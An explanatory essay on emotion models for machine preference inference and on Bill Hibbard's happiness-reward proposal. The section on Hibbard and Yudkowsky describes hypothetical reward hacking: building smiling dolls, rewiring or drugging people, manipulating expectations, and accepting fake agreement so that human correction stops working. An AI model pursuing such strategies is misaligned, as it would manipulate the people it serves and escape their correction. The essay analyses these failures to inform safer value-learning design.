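# How models of human emotion shape what machines infer about human preferences

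## From a feeling to a preference: the models of emotion and the inference they support

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from their choices, words or reactions. It is a large part of value learning, which aims to build machines that learn what people value from evidence instead of following a fixed goal. Most of this work starts from behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the main approach. This method treats a person as if they were pursuing a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and searches for the function that best explains what they did. Someone who walks past the near café to reach the far one presumably gives the far one the higher number.

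Choices are imperfect evidence of what people prefer. Inferring preferences from choices assumes that people act almost optimally, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what they want. People also experience much that they did not choose. A dinner guest did not choose the menu, for example, so the guest's expression when the plate arrives may be the host's only evidence. Researchers have therefore turned to affect, a broad term for emotions, moods and simple pleasantness or unpleasantness. This interest is fairly recent. In 2017, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, still found only a small literature on human emotion as a signal for teaching machines.

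Feelings and preferences are different, though. The paper on machine theory of mind warns that even inverse reinforcement learning, strictly speaking, recovers the total value a person puts on an outcome, not the psychological reward that helped produce that value. A smile, if it measures either, is presumably closer to the reward, so inferring a preference from it requires a theory of what smiles mean.

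### From wishes to a face, and back

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) combines several lines of research into a causal chain. A person comes to an event with desires and beliefs, including an expectation of what will happen. The person then appraises the outcome, judging it against those desires and beliefs, and an emotion follows. The emotion shows in the person's face, voice or posture and makes some actions more likely. An onlooker sees the outcome and the expression, but not the desires, beliefs or emotion.

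To work back from what is visible, the onlooker can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(wants | signal, event) ∝ P(signal | wants, event) × P(wants)

The last term is the prior, how probable a given want seemed before anything happened. The term before it is the likelihood model, the assumed probability of each signal given what the person wants and what happened. Multiplying the two for every possible want and scaling the results to add up to one gives the revised belief.

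A host sees a guest smile at a dish and wants to infer whether the guest likes it. The host has no idea beforehand, so the prior is 0.5. Suppose that people who like a dish smile at it with probability 0.8, and people who do not like it smile with probability 0.3. Multiplying each figure by the prior gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the probability that the guest likes the dish is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73. But guests also smile to be polite. If the host accounts for this by raising the 0.3 to 0.7, the products become 0.40 and 0.35, and the same smile gives a probability of only 0.53, barely above the prior.

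Seeing more smiles does not correct a bad likelihood model. Suppose the guest comes to dinner five times, gets the same dish and smiles every time, and the host counts each smile as separate evidence. The host's probability that the guest likes the dish rises to 0.99 with the 0.3 figure, but only to 0.66 with the 0.7 figure. If the guest really is polite, the host who ignored politeness has become almost certain on weak evidence. If the guest smiles just as readily at food he hates, the two likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.5 after any number of dinners. Statisticians would call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of this evidence can distinguish the rival explanations. The host then needs another kind of evidence, such as whether the guest takes seconds or how he looks when he eats the dish alone.

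Manners interfere between the feeling and the face. Expectations interfere earlier, between the want and the feeling, and to show this the formula needs a place for the feeling itself. The version that Ong and colleagues give is, in words:

P(wants, beliefs | signal, event) ∝ P(wants, beliefs) × Σ P(signal | feeling) × P(feeling | wants, beliefs, event)

For each feeling the person might have had, the observer multiplies the chance that these wants and beliefs would produce it by the chance that the feeling would produce this facial expression, then adds up the results. This is reverse appraisal, a term from Celso de Melo and colleagues for reasoning from someone's emotional reaction back to the appraisal behind it, and from there to their wishes and beliefs. If a gift makes someone surprised and happy, they probably wanted it and did not expect it.

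Inferring what people want from how they feel requires accounting for their beliefs, because the same outcome can produce different emotions in people with the same preference. In an earlier paper, *Affective cognition*, the same three researchers (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) point out that winning $100 excites a person who expected $50 and disappoints a person who expected $200, though both presumably prefer more money to less. They showed observers a character playing a gambling game and asked how the character felt. The answers depended on both the amount won and the prediction error, which is the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. Observers thought that falling short of an expectation would hurt more than exceeding it by the same amount would please, and that narrowly missing a better prize would make the character feel worse. In another experiment, observers were told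 how the character felt and guessed what had happened, and their guesses closely matched the predictions of Bayes' rule.

A machine that treats pleasure as liking will therefore make predictable errors. For example, a guest who dreaded the meal may smile at a mediocre dish, while a regular who came for the chef's best dish may look disappointed by one he would happily order again.

Observers can use reverse appraisal to infer even a person's motives. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who wrote stories in which someone puts white powder into a colleague's coffee, the colleague lives or dies, and the first person reacts, for instance with surprise. Readers judged whether this person had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether they had meant harm. A Bayesian model much like the formula above tracked the readers' answers, although it assumed that observers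 recognize the emotion from the face without error.

All of these experiments test how people reason about feelings, not whether their conclusions are right. Ong and colleagues state that an observer's theory of emotion need not match how emotions work. The observer may consider features of the event that the person being observed never considered, as when someone applies the norms of another culture, or may be mistaken about what that person expected. A machine that reproduced human judgments perfectly would reproduce these mistakes too.

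The designer also has to choose how to represent the feeling in the middle of the formula, such as by a word from a list, a point on a scale, or a description. The face can reveal wants only through that representation. If two combinations of wants and beliefs lead to the same words with the same probabilities, a machine can't tell them apart from faces alone, however many it sees.

### What each model of emotion keeps

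The best-known list of basic emotions is Paul Ekman's. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), he argues that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate states that evolved to deal with recurring problems of life, each with its own signal, physiology and kind of triggering event. He had once thought that a scale from unpleasant to pleasant was enough to distinguish emotions, but he changed his mind when he and others found that people in very different cultures labelled facial expressions the same way. Other psychologists dispute that finding. Ekman treats each basic emotion as a family of related states, and he and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger alone.

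A label of this kind can hold quite specific information about an event. On Ekman's account, someone who sees a look of disgust knows that the person has met something offensive to taste or smell, literally or metaphorically, and will probably turn away from it, which is close to knowing a preference. Stein and Trabasso, whom he cites, tie happiness to attaining or keeping a goal, sadness to failing to attain one, and anger to someone causing the loss of one. The label alone omits how strong the feeling is and what it is about. A guest whose face shows enjoyment may be enjoying the food, the company or a joke. Surprise is an even weaker guide to what a person wants, because it shows only that something differed from what the person believed, and the outcome may be better or worse than expected.

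Ekman's theory can account for the polite guest. He and Friesen proposed in 1969 that the presence of other people can amplify or dampen an expression, depending on the setting and the relationships between them. But when a classifier outputs one of six emotion words, that output doesn't include who else was present.

James Russell, by contrast, kept the scale. His *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980) arranged feelings in a circle around two axes: valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is, whatever the valence). Excitement lies between pleasure and high arousal, and depression lies opposite it. Russell had 36 students sort 28 words, such as "happy", "tense" and "gloomy", into eight groups and then arrange the groups in a circle. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the words lay around the edge of the circle.

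The circle records degrees of feeling, which a list of six words loses. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025) recommends it as often superior to categories for this reason, citing anger and excitement, which are both highly activated but differ in valence. The circle separates that pair, but Russell's own plot puts "afraid" and "angry" almost side by side, even though they call for different conclusions about what a person wants. A frightened person wants to avoid something that may happen, while an angry person more often blames somebody for something that already has. A machine that records only "unpleasant, activated" cannot tell which conclusion to draw.

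In a 1978 study, Russell had looked for dimensions beyond these two and found some, but he interpreted them as beliefs about an emotion's causes or consequences, not as part of the emotion itself. That distinction seems reasonable for a psychologist mapping feelings, but it excludes the beliefs about causes that anyone trying to infer preferences needs.

A third axis, dominance, recovers a little of what the circle leaves out. Albert Mehrabian and Russell added it to represent, roughly, the sense of being in control rather than at the mercy of events. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) lists their pleasure–arousal–dominance model as an early model that preceded the circle, while Moerland and colleagues trace the third axis further back, to Charles Osgood. Anger usually comes with some feeling of power and fear with little,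 so dominance helps distinguish them. The record still doesn't include what the person feels powerful or powerless about.

Appraisal theorists begin with the judgment that produces the feeling. Magda Arnold pioneered the empirical form of the theory in 1960, according to *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (2024), and Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer developed other versions. In *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026) use the example of a snake to explain the usual two stages. In primary appraisal, a person judges whether the event matters to their well-being (is the snake dangerous?), and in secondary appraisal, whether they can cope with it (can they get away?). Theorists also commonly consider novelty, whether the event helps or harms a goal, and who was responsible. Several teams have turned such lists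 into formal models, including the OCC model of Ortony, Clore and Collins, which *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (2026) describes as one of the most widely adopted in computing.

If a record of a guest's appraisals shows that the guest hoped for fish, expected beef, got fish and credits the host, it leaves little to infer about the guest's preference for fish. But hopes and expectations can't be observed directly, so the host must already know the guest's goals or guess them, and those goals are what the host wanted to find out. Moerland and colleagues add that appraisal theories describe the structure of emotion well but do less to explain where the appraisals come from. Such a record also has no obvious place for a low mood after a bad night's sleep, which isn't an evaluation of anything.

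*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes Lisa Feldman Barrett's position as a challenge to treating emotion categories as natural kinds, that is, as real divisions in nature. *A Multi-task Neural Approach for Emotion Attribution, Classification and Summarization* (2018) describes the wider constructionist view, in which emotions emerge from more basic ingredients of thought and feeling. In an older, partly similar theory by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, a person may interpret a racing heart as anxiety in an exam and as attraction on a date. A constructionist record would hold the bodily state, the situation and the concept the person used to make sense of them. It would have no fixed mapping from each emotion to a face, so the host could not look up a general value of P(smile | enjoyment) and would have to estimate it by watching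 this guest, or guests like him, at this kind of table. This would suit the polite guest well but would take far more data than one mapping for everybody.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner kept categories but increased their number, identifying 27 distinguishable kinds of reported emotional experience with continuous gradients between them. They call this map a semantic space. It is detailed enough to separate relief from joy, and relief is a good clue that the guest had expected worse. Because of the gradients, *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* cautions that two observers can agree on how pleasant a feeling is and still label it differently, and that a change of label may only mean the feeling lay near a boundary between categories.

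The map records the kind of feeling but not its object. Ong and colleagues raise this objection against representing an emotion as any list of numbers, however long. John may simply be angry, or angry about a bad result, or angry about the unfair procedure that led to it. All three could fall at the same point on the map, yet they have different causes and lead to different behaviour. If John minded the procedure, someone who responds by improving his result will disappoint him. Ong and colleagues want a representation that can at least express "angry at" somebody and "sad because" of something, and they think that finding a good one may be the largest hurdle the field faces.

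### What systems use

Engineers have mostly chosen the lists and the scales. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 154 papers on detecting emotion in text. Most used discrete categories, most often Ekman's six, followed by Robert Plutchik's eight. A few used dimensions, and fewer still used appraisals. The reviewers complain that guilt and loneliness are both grouped under "sadness". The same problem affects inferences about preferences, since a lonely person wants company and a guilty one may want to make amends. The available data may partly explain the imbalance. Among the datasets the reviewers list, the two with appraisal labels hold 1,001 and 1,091 texts, while one that uses five emotion words holds 530,000 Facebook posts.

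Researchers who work from brain signals favour dimensional models of emotion, but *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that most systems predict only valence and arousal. It also reports that researchers often simplify the task by dividing each dimension into high and low. Combining these divisions gives only four categories for all human feelings.

A tabulation from November 2025 shows the mixture in work on sound. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, screened about 500 papers and found 30 that apply preference learning to audio. Nineteen of these appear in their table of emotion representations:

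| Representation of emotion | Papers |
|---|---|
| Four to six basic emotions | 8 |
| Valence, arousal and dominance | 4 |
| Valence and arousal | 2 |
| Dimensions together with 7 or 12 categories | 2 |
| Valence, arousal and tension | 1 |
| Valence, arousal, power and expectation | 1 |
| Three levels of polarity | 1 |

The table has no separate row for appraisal. A 2016 paper on speech comes closest by adding power and expectation to the usual two dimensions. Its system is the only one of the nineteen that accounts for what the speaker expected. In these papers, "preference" refers to rankings of audio clips, such as which of two recordings sounds happier or more natural, not to what the speaker wants.

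The title of a paper on video, *EmoPrefer*, can mislead in the same way. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "emotion preference" to mean a judge's choice between two written descriptions of a filmed person's emotional state. Unlike a label or a pair of numbers, a free-text description can include the object of a feeling and its cause, but it is harder to check. Three annotators who had passed a screening test agreed on the better description about 69 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

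Language models have also made it easier to use appraisals in emotion detection. Belay and colleagues observe that most systems still assign emotion labels directly from text, without the appraisal that would explain the feeling. They prompted five models to reason through the steps of appraisal theory, or of Schachter and Singer's theory, before answering. On a task where a text may carry several emotions at once, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, rose by between 0.5 and 28.1 per cent over ordinary step-by-step prompting, depending on the model and the language. Because the task scored emotion labels, the gain cannot show that the models got the appraisals right, and the researchers do not treat the explanations as validated accounts of what went on in anyone's mind.

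*PAIR* (2026) comes closer to checking inferences against the person concerned. It describes a conversational agent that estimates how users feel, and compares those estimates with the users' own ratings. The average error on valence was 1.68 with a dictionary that scores individual words, 1.33 with a language model that read the whole context, and 1.20 when the model also worked through an appraisal. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the context, and the explicit use of appraisal theory added less. Fourteen participants described cases in which the agent inferred a feeling or its cause even though they had used no emotion words, and one valued its ability to identify the cause of an emotion she could not name.

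## Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, hoped to make very intelligent machines safe by having them want people to be happy. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected the older idea of giving robots laws to obey, as in Isaac Asimov's stories. He wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. A learning machine needs values anyway, to reinforce some of its behaviour and discourage the rest. In humans these values are emotions, so Hibbard wanted to give machines the emotion of unconditional love for all humans.

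### From a recogniser to a reward

Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what they had learned into a much more capable machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The capable machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use these predictions as values, so that it could choose actions for their later effects. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

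He gave no formula, but for a single person the core of the plan comes to this:

reward = R(face, voice, posture), where R is +1 for "happy" and −1 for "unhappy"

The recogniser, R, outputs valence reduced to two values. Hibbard's machine is rewarded for the feeling itself and does no reverse appraisal. The output shows whether a person is happy, but not what they are happy about, what they expected or what they would have chosen. A host rewarded this way would get +1 whether a dinner guest smiled because he got the fish he hoped for or because the host kept refilling his glass.

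In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) considers a complex formula for human well-being but prefers to let people express their own well-being through their happiness, because this best respects their freedom. Nobody then has to list what people want, since getting it will presumably make them happier. But things other than what they want can also make them happier, and a powerful machine might find many of them.

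Hibbard foresaw that a machine maximising average happiness might raise its score by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose that happiness runs from −1 to +1, nine people score +1 and a tenth scores −0.5. The average is 0.85, and it rises to 1 if the tenth person dies. In his 2001 column, Hibbard warned against relying on a single number of this kind and offered a mother's love, which values each child, as a model. Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he suggested counting people after death as maximally unhappy. In the example, the death would then lower the average to 0.8. He also wanted unhappiness to count more than happiness, and long-term happiness to be weighted heavily relative to immediate pleasure. By 2008 he had changed the target to long-term life satisfaction, as people themselves express it.

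### The objection from tiny smiling faces

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 plan as an example of technical failure. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky asks whether a machine with this reward and enough power would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it may be able to make objects that the recogniser also classifies as smiles, far more easily than it could make a person happy.

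More generally, training examples do not determine which concept a learner picks up. Yudkowsky develops this point in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted all 100 photographs they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true.

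There are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures made of four black or white pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting still fit every label. Any unlabeled picture counts as a smile in exactly half of those 64 ways. For images 256 pixels on a side, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number.

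A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some ways of generalising over others, and the labelled pictures don't guarantee that the trainer shares it. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with three smiles marked positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. These examples fit both a concept that covers only human smiles and one that also covers molecular smiley faces. The host in the earlier example could discover that a guest was only being polite by watching him eat alone, but here the two concepts may classify everything the trainers thought to show the machine in the same way and differ only after it has become powerful.

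### Hibbard's replies

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) protested that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any present-day human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they require a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

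Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the machine is its code, so there is no separate machine to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. In a second email six days later (2006), he distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any network can tell a molecular smiley from a smiling human, since the two images differ. Whether it puts them in the same class depends on the concept it has learned, and more computing power does not change that. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same tank photographs.

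Yudkowsky has the better argument against the 2001 design, because the engineers finish the recogniser first and then leave it unchanged. The later machine may understand that a smiley is not a person, but that understanding doesn't reach the part that issues the reward. Still, the arithmetic shows only that the examples permit the bad concept, not that a good learner would choose it. Hibbard also points out that engineers can train even simple networks to separate smileys from faces, though they would have to think of doing so. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, finds it entirely plausible that trainers would forget to include mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, and wonders how many other cases seem too obvious for people to notice.

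Hibbard's other reply was that he had already replaced the fixed recogniser. His 2004 design has two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognises. If the recogniser starts to count dolls as people, humans can object and it can learn otherwise. In his third email (2006), Hibbard added that people broadly agree on how to classify things, which is how they know what others mean. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people.

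Unlike the 2001 design, the 2004 design lets people correct a mistake that they catch early. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two, because the machine also has to recognise agreement. He imagined it accepting tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" People can correct the machine only while their objections reach it and count, and the current recogniser decides whose agreement counts. If it has begun to mistake dolls for people, it will count the dolls' apparent agreement too.

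### The concession of 2012

Hibbard was still fairly confident in April 2012, when he told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that capability does not imply motivation. Hibbard also listed some tricky problems in turning human values into a goal for a machine. One was that a person's preferences change with experience, and he noted that propaganda works.

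By September he had accepted that a problem of this kind was fatal to his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified. Dewey argues in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that such a machine has the goal of maximising its expected reward, which does not match human goals. Hibbard still rejected the smiling-faces argument, though he now called it moot. Soares describes machines that build smiling dolls and adds in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged "this flaw", but Hibbard had acknowledged a different one.

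The recogniser is wrong to count the dolls as happy, but it can be entirely correct about the altered people, because they really are happy. In an example from Muehlhauser, rewiring people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars is easier for a machine than building a utopia for people as they are.

Suppose a machine looks after 100 people, none of them happy yet, and earns one point for each happy person it recognises. It can make 60 of them happy by honest effort. The table compares this with three other actions, using invented figures. The last column is based on the assumption that people today would reject all three.

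| Action | Recogniser that errs | Perfect recogniser of happiness | People's present values judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve people's lives | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Build a million smiling dolls | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix a smile on every face | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alter people so that anything makes them happy | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the faulty recogniser, the machine builds dolls. With perfect recognition, the dolls are worthless, but the machine alters everybody because 100 is still more than 60. The third action comes from *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky argues that even a flawless concept of a smile would lead a superintelligence to wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This changes people's bodies, but it is still a failure of recognition because a forced smile does not show happiness.

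Soares describes how patching the goal to rule out dolls can lead a machine to alter people instead. If the designers require the emotions to come from real humans, the machine may drug people, and if drugs are forbidden, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Less drastic methods, such as persuasion, could also work, so the incentive to change people's emotions matters for any system rewarded according to an emotion score, including language models trained on a simulated user's feelings.

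In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore argues that such scenarios are incoherent. He says a machine required to check its plans with its designers will ask before it rewires anyone. That could be a safeguard if the machine is not allowed to act without asking, but it would be an addition to Hibbard's reward. If the machine is only rewarded for the programmers' satisfaction, it may earn the most reward by rewiring them, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out.

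### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the 2012 paper that replaced his earlier plan, removes the gain from altering people. A first system only observes people and builds a model of the world, including each person's values. Separate agents of human-level intelligence interact with people in the meantime. A second system then chooses actions. To score a possible future, it shows a simulation of that future to a model of each person as they are today, and the modelled person answers with a number between 0 and 1. In outline:

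score of a future = average over people of f(its value to the person as they are now)

The function f gives more credit for raising a low number than for raising a high one by the same amount, so the system helps the worst-off first. If the system instead asked people as they would be in that future, someone rewired to love life in a jar would answer close to 1, even though they would presumably answer close to 0 today. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at the start, so the system gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

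Hibbard admitted several weaknesses in his design. The modelled person evaluates a future without living in it, human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function, and he could not prove that the design avoids all unintended behaviour. Present values may also be a poor standard, since a severely depressed person may see no value in any future, even one in which treatment has worked. Hibbard wanted the system to relearn people's values periodically, but saw risks in that too. Seven years later, in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he still left open how people today would value futures in which their values are changed.

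### Whether a richer model of emotion would help

Replacing "happy or unhappy" with Ekman's six emotions, or with Cowen and Keltner's 27, would do little to stop a machine from earning reward by making dolls that look happy. A machine that can give a doll a smile can also give it a look of relief, and a recogniser with 27 outputs has more boundaries to learn from the same pictures. Adding arousal to valence would not help either, since a doll can look excited or calm. Finer labels would mainly reduce errors about real people, such as mistaking relief for joy.

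A system that uses appraisal does better here because it has to take into account what caused the smile, and it may detect that a machine moulded it. Such a smile is no better evidence of a wish than the smile of a guest who smiles at everything. But the system must already be able to identify the kind of thing that has wishes, and if it learned to do this from labelled examples, Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

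Modeling emotions as categories or scales does not prevent a machine from altering people to make them happy, since an altered person really does feel enjoyment and is at the pleasant end of the scale. Modeling appraisal may even give the machine easier ways to earn reward. Because feelings depend partly on expectations, a machine rewarded for pleasant surprises could tell everyone to expect $20 and then hand out $50, even if it could have given them $100. It could also persuade people to want less.

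An appraisal, however, records what the person wanted separately from how the person feels. A designer can keep the record from before the machine acted and judge the outcome against it, much as Hibbard's 2012 design does. A score from unhappy to happy doesn't allow this because it doesn't record what the person wanted. The reward rule still has to specify the earlier wants, because a machine rewarded whenever wants and outcomes match can earn that reward by changing the wants.

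## Learning a task from an observer's face

Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, but several teams have built small systems on the same principle. A camera films a person watching a robot or a game-playing program, and software converts the person's facial expressions into reward for the robot or program. The tasks are simple, so an experimenter can check whether the machine did what the person wanted. Some systems label the person's emotion and look up the reward value assigned to that label, while others learn to estimate the value directly from facial movements.

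### A fixed table from emotion to reward

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained a small robot car to find its way through a maze while a person watched it. A neural network sorted each image of the person's face into one of eight classes: Ekman's six basic emotions, contempt and "neutral". A fixed table then converted the class to a reward:

| Label | Reward |
|---|---|
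| Happy | +1 |
| Anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness | −1 |

The researchers list no reward for "neutral" or for "surprise", which can be pleasant or unpleasant. The classifier separates five unpleasant emotions, but the table gives them all the same reward, so the car has only two values, like Hibbard's machine. Fear of a crash that the car could still avoid therefore produces the same reward as anger at one that has just happened.

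The car keeps two estimates for each action it could take. Q is the total reward it can expect from the task itself, for instance for reaching the goal. H is the feedback it can expect from the person. It chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(situation, action) + α_h × H(situation, action)

Both weights start at 1. The weight on the person, α_h, shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and eventually to almost nothing. The face helps the car explore early on, and the task's own reward corrects the car later. This protects the car from a bad table, but only because somebody has already written down the goal of the maze, whereas in preference inference the goal is unknown.

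To test the method under controlled conditions, Arakawa and colleagues replaced the person with a program in two simulated games. In the maze game, the program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 when it did not. The feedback often came a step or two late, sometimes didn't come at all, and in some runs stopped after 30 rounds. The combined method learned faster than methods that used only the task's reward or only the feedback. Adding the feedback directly to the task's reward also helped when the feedback was prompt, but delay removed the advantage.

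In a video-recorded demonstration, the real car learned its maze well even though the classifier got the sign of the feedback wrong about 15 per cent of the time. If such errors are random, a good move earns an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 instead of 1, and a bad move −0.70 instead of −1, so the car needs more feedback but learns the same thing. Errors that depend on the situation do more damage. For example, if someone smiles in embarrassment at 60 per cent of crashes and scowls at the rest, crashes earn an average reward of +0.20, even if the classifier reads every face correctly. The 15 per cent figure covers only errors in labelling faces and excludes cases where a person's expression doesn't match what they wanted.

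Asking people to use their faces deliberately makes that earlier step more dependable. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that participants in their own and similar projects knew they were supposed to teach with their expressions. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 people train a program to play a version of the video game Super Mario. Telling trainers to use facial expressions, and having them compete, made it easier to predict from their faces whether their feedback was positive or negative. In a follow-up simulation, a program could learn from these predictions alone. But someone who smiles to say "good" is using their face much like a button, so these results don't show whether a machine can learn from people who are not trying to teach it.

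### How often the expected face comes with the emotion

A table like the one in *DQN-TAMER* relies on what Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call the common view. On this view, each emotion has its own configuration of facial movements, which reveals the emotion. Their review covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Barrett and colleagues asked whether people regularly scowl when angry (reliability), whether they scowl only when angry (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across people, situations and cultures (generalisability).

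They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. Much of the evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. Its 2018 version covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 19 per cent of emotional events, and its intensity had a correlation of 0.32 with a measure of the emotion.

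A later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), separated complete expressions from partial ones. Complete expressions, which coders identified muscle by muscle, accompanied the emotion 13 per cent of the time. Including partial expressions raised this to 23 per cent. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. Disgust was most closely linked to its expected face, and surprise least. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites very similar averages, 22 per cent and 0.31, from 76 studies with 4,487 participants.

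Barrett and colleagues describe similar results from two field studies of people who had just won judo matches. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which many psychologists have taken as a sign of real happiness. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners produced one, all while interacting with other people. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the winner's reported happiness did. A machine that used the table from *DQN-TAMER* would have failed to detect the pleasure of most of these winners.

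Posed faces match the common view better than spontaneous ones do, perhaps because people pose what they believe an emotion looks like. This is a problem for engineers because, as Cui and colleagues note, common training sets for computer vision contain exaggerated or acted expressions. A classifier can score well on these images but still perform poorly on the face of someone watching a robot vacuum.

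The percentages above are easy to misread, because the value of an expression as evidence also depends on how often it appears without the emotion. Suppose that happy people smile 23 per cent of the time and that a given person is as likely to be happy as not. If people who are not happy smile 5 per cent of the time, a smile raises the probability of happiness from 0.5 to 0.82. If they smile 20 per cent of the time, it raises the probability only to 0.53. An expression that rarely accompanies an emotion can therefore still be strong evidence of it, as long as it hardly ever appears for other reasons. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion, so nobody can do this calculation with real figures for most emotions. They do report, for example, that people can produce Duchenne smiles on purpose when they are not happy, and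 often smile this way to signal submission or friendliness.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) disputes the pessimistic reading. It argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols's own data show a substantial link, about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects in that field and personality research. It also argues that the link would look even stronger if their main analyses had included certain studies, such as those that compare the same person at different moments and those that measure "amusement" instead of happiness. Comparisons within a person matter for machines that spend a long time with one user, because these machines could learn what is normal for that user. But an effect that is large by the standards of psychology can still be small for an engineer. A correlation of 0.30 means that the emotion's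 intensity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the expression's intensity.

Cowen and Keltner, who mapped 27 kinds of emotional experience, argue that the debate has focused too narrowly on six emotions and one typical face for each. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), they and their colleagues used neural networks to find 16 kinds of expression in online videos and relate them to contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions. The collection held six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). Each kind of expression had its own pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70 per cent preserved across 12 regions of the world.

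This is good evidence that people's faces vary with their circumstances in a regular way. It is much weaker evidence of what they felt, because the study relates faces to occasions and not to reports of feeling. If an expression is more common at weddings than elsewhere, a machine that sees it can guess that there is a wedding, but it can't tell whether a particular guest is glad to be there.

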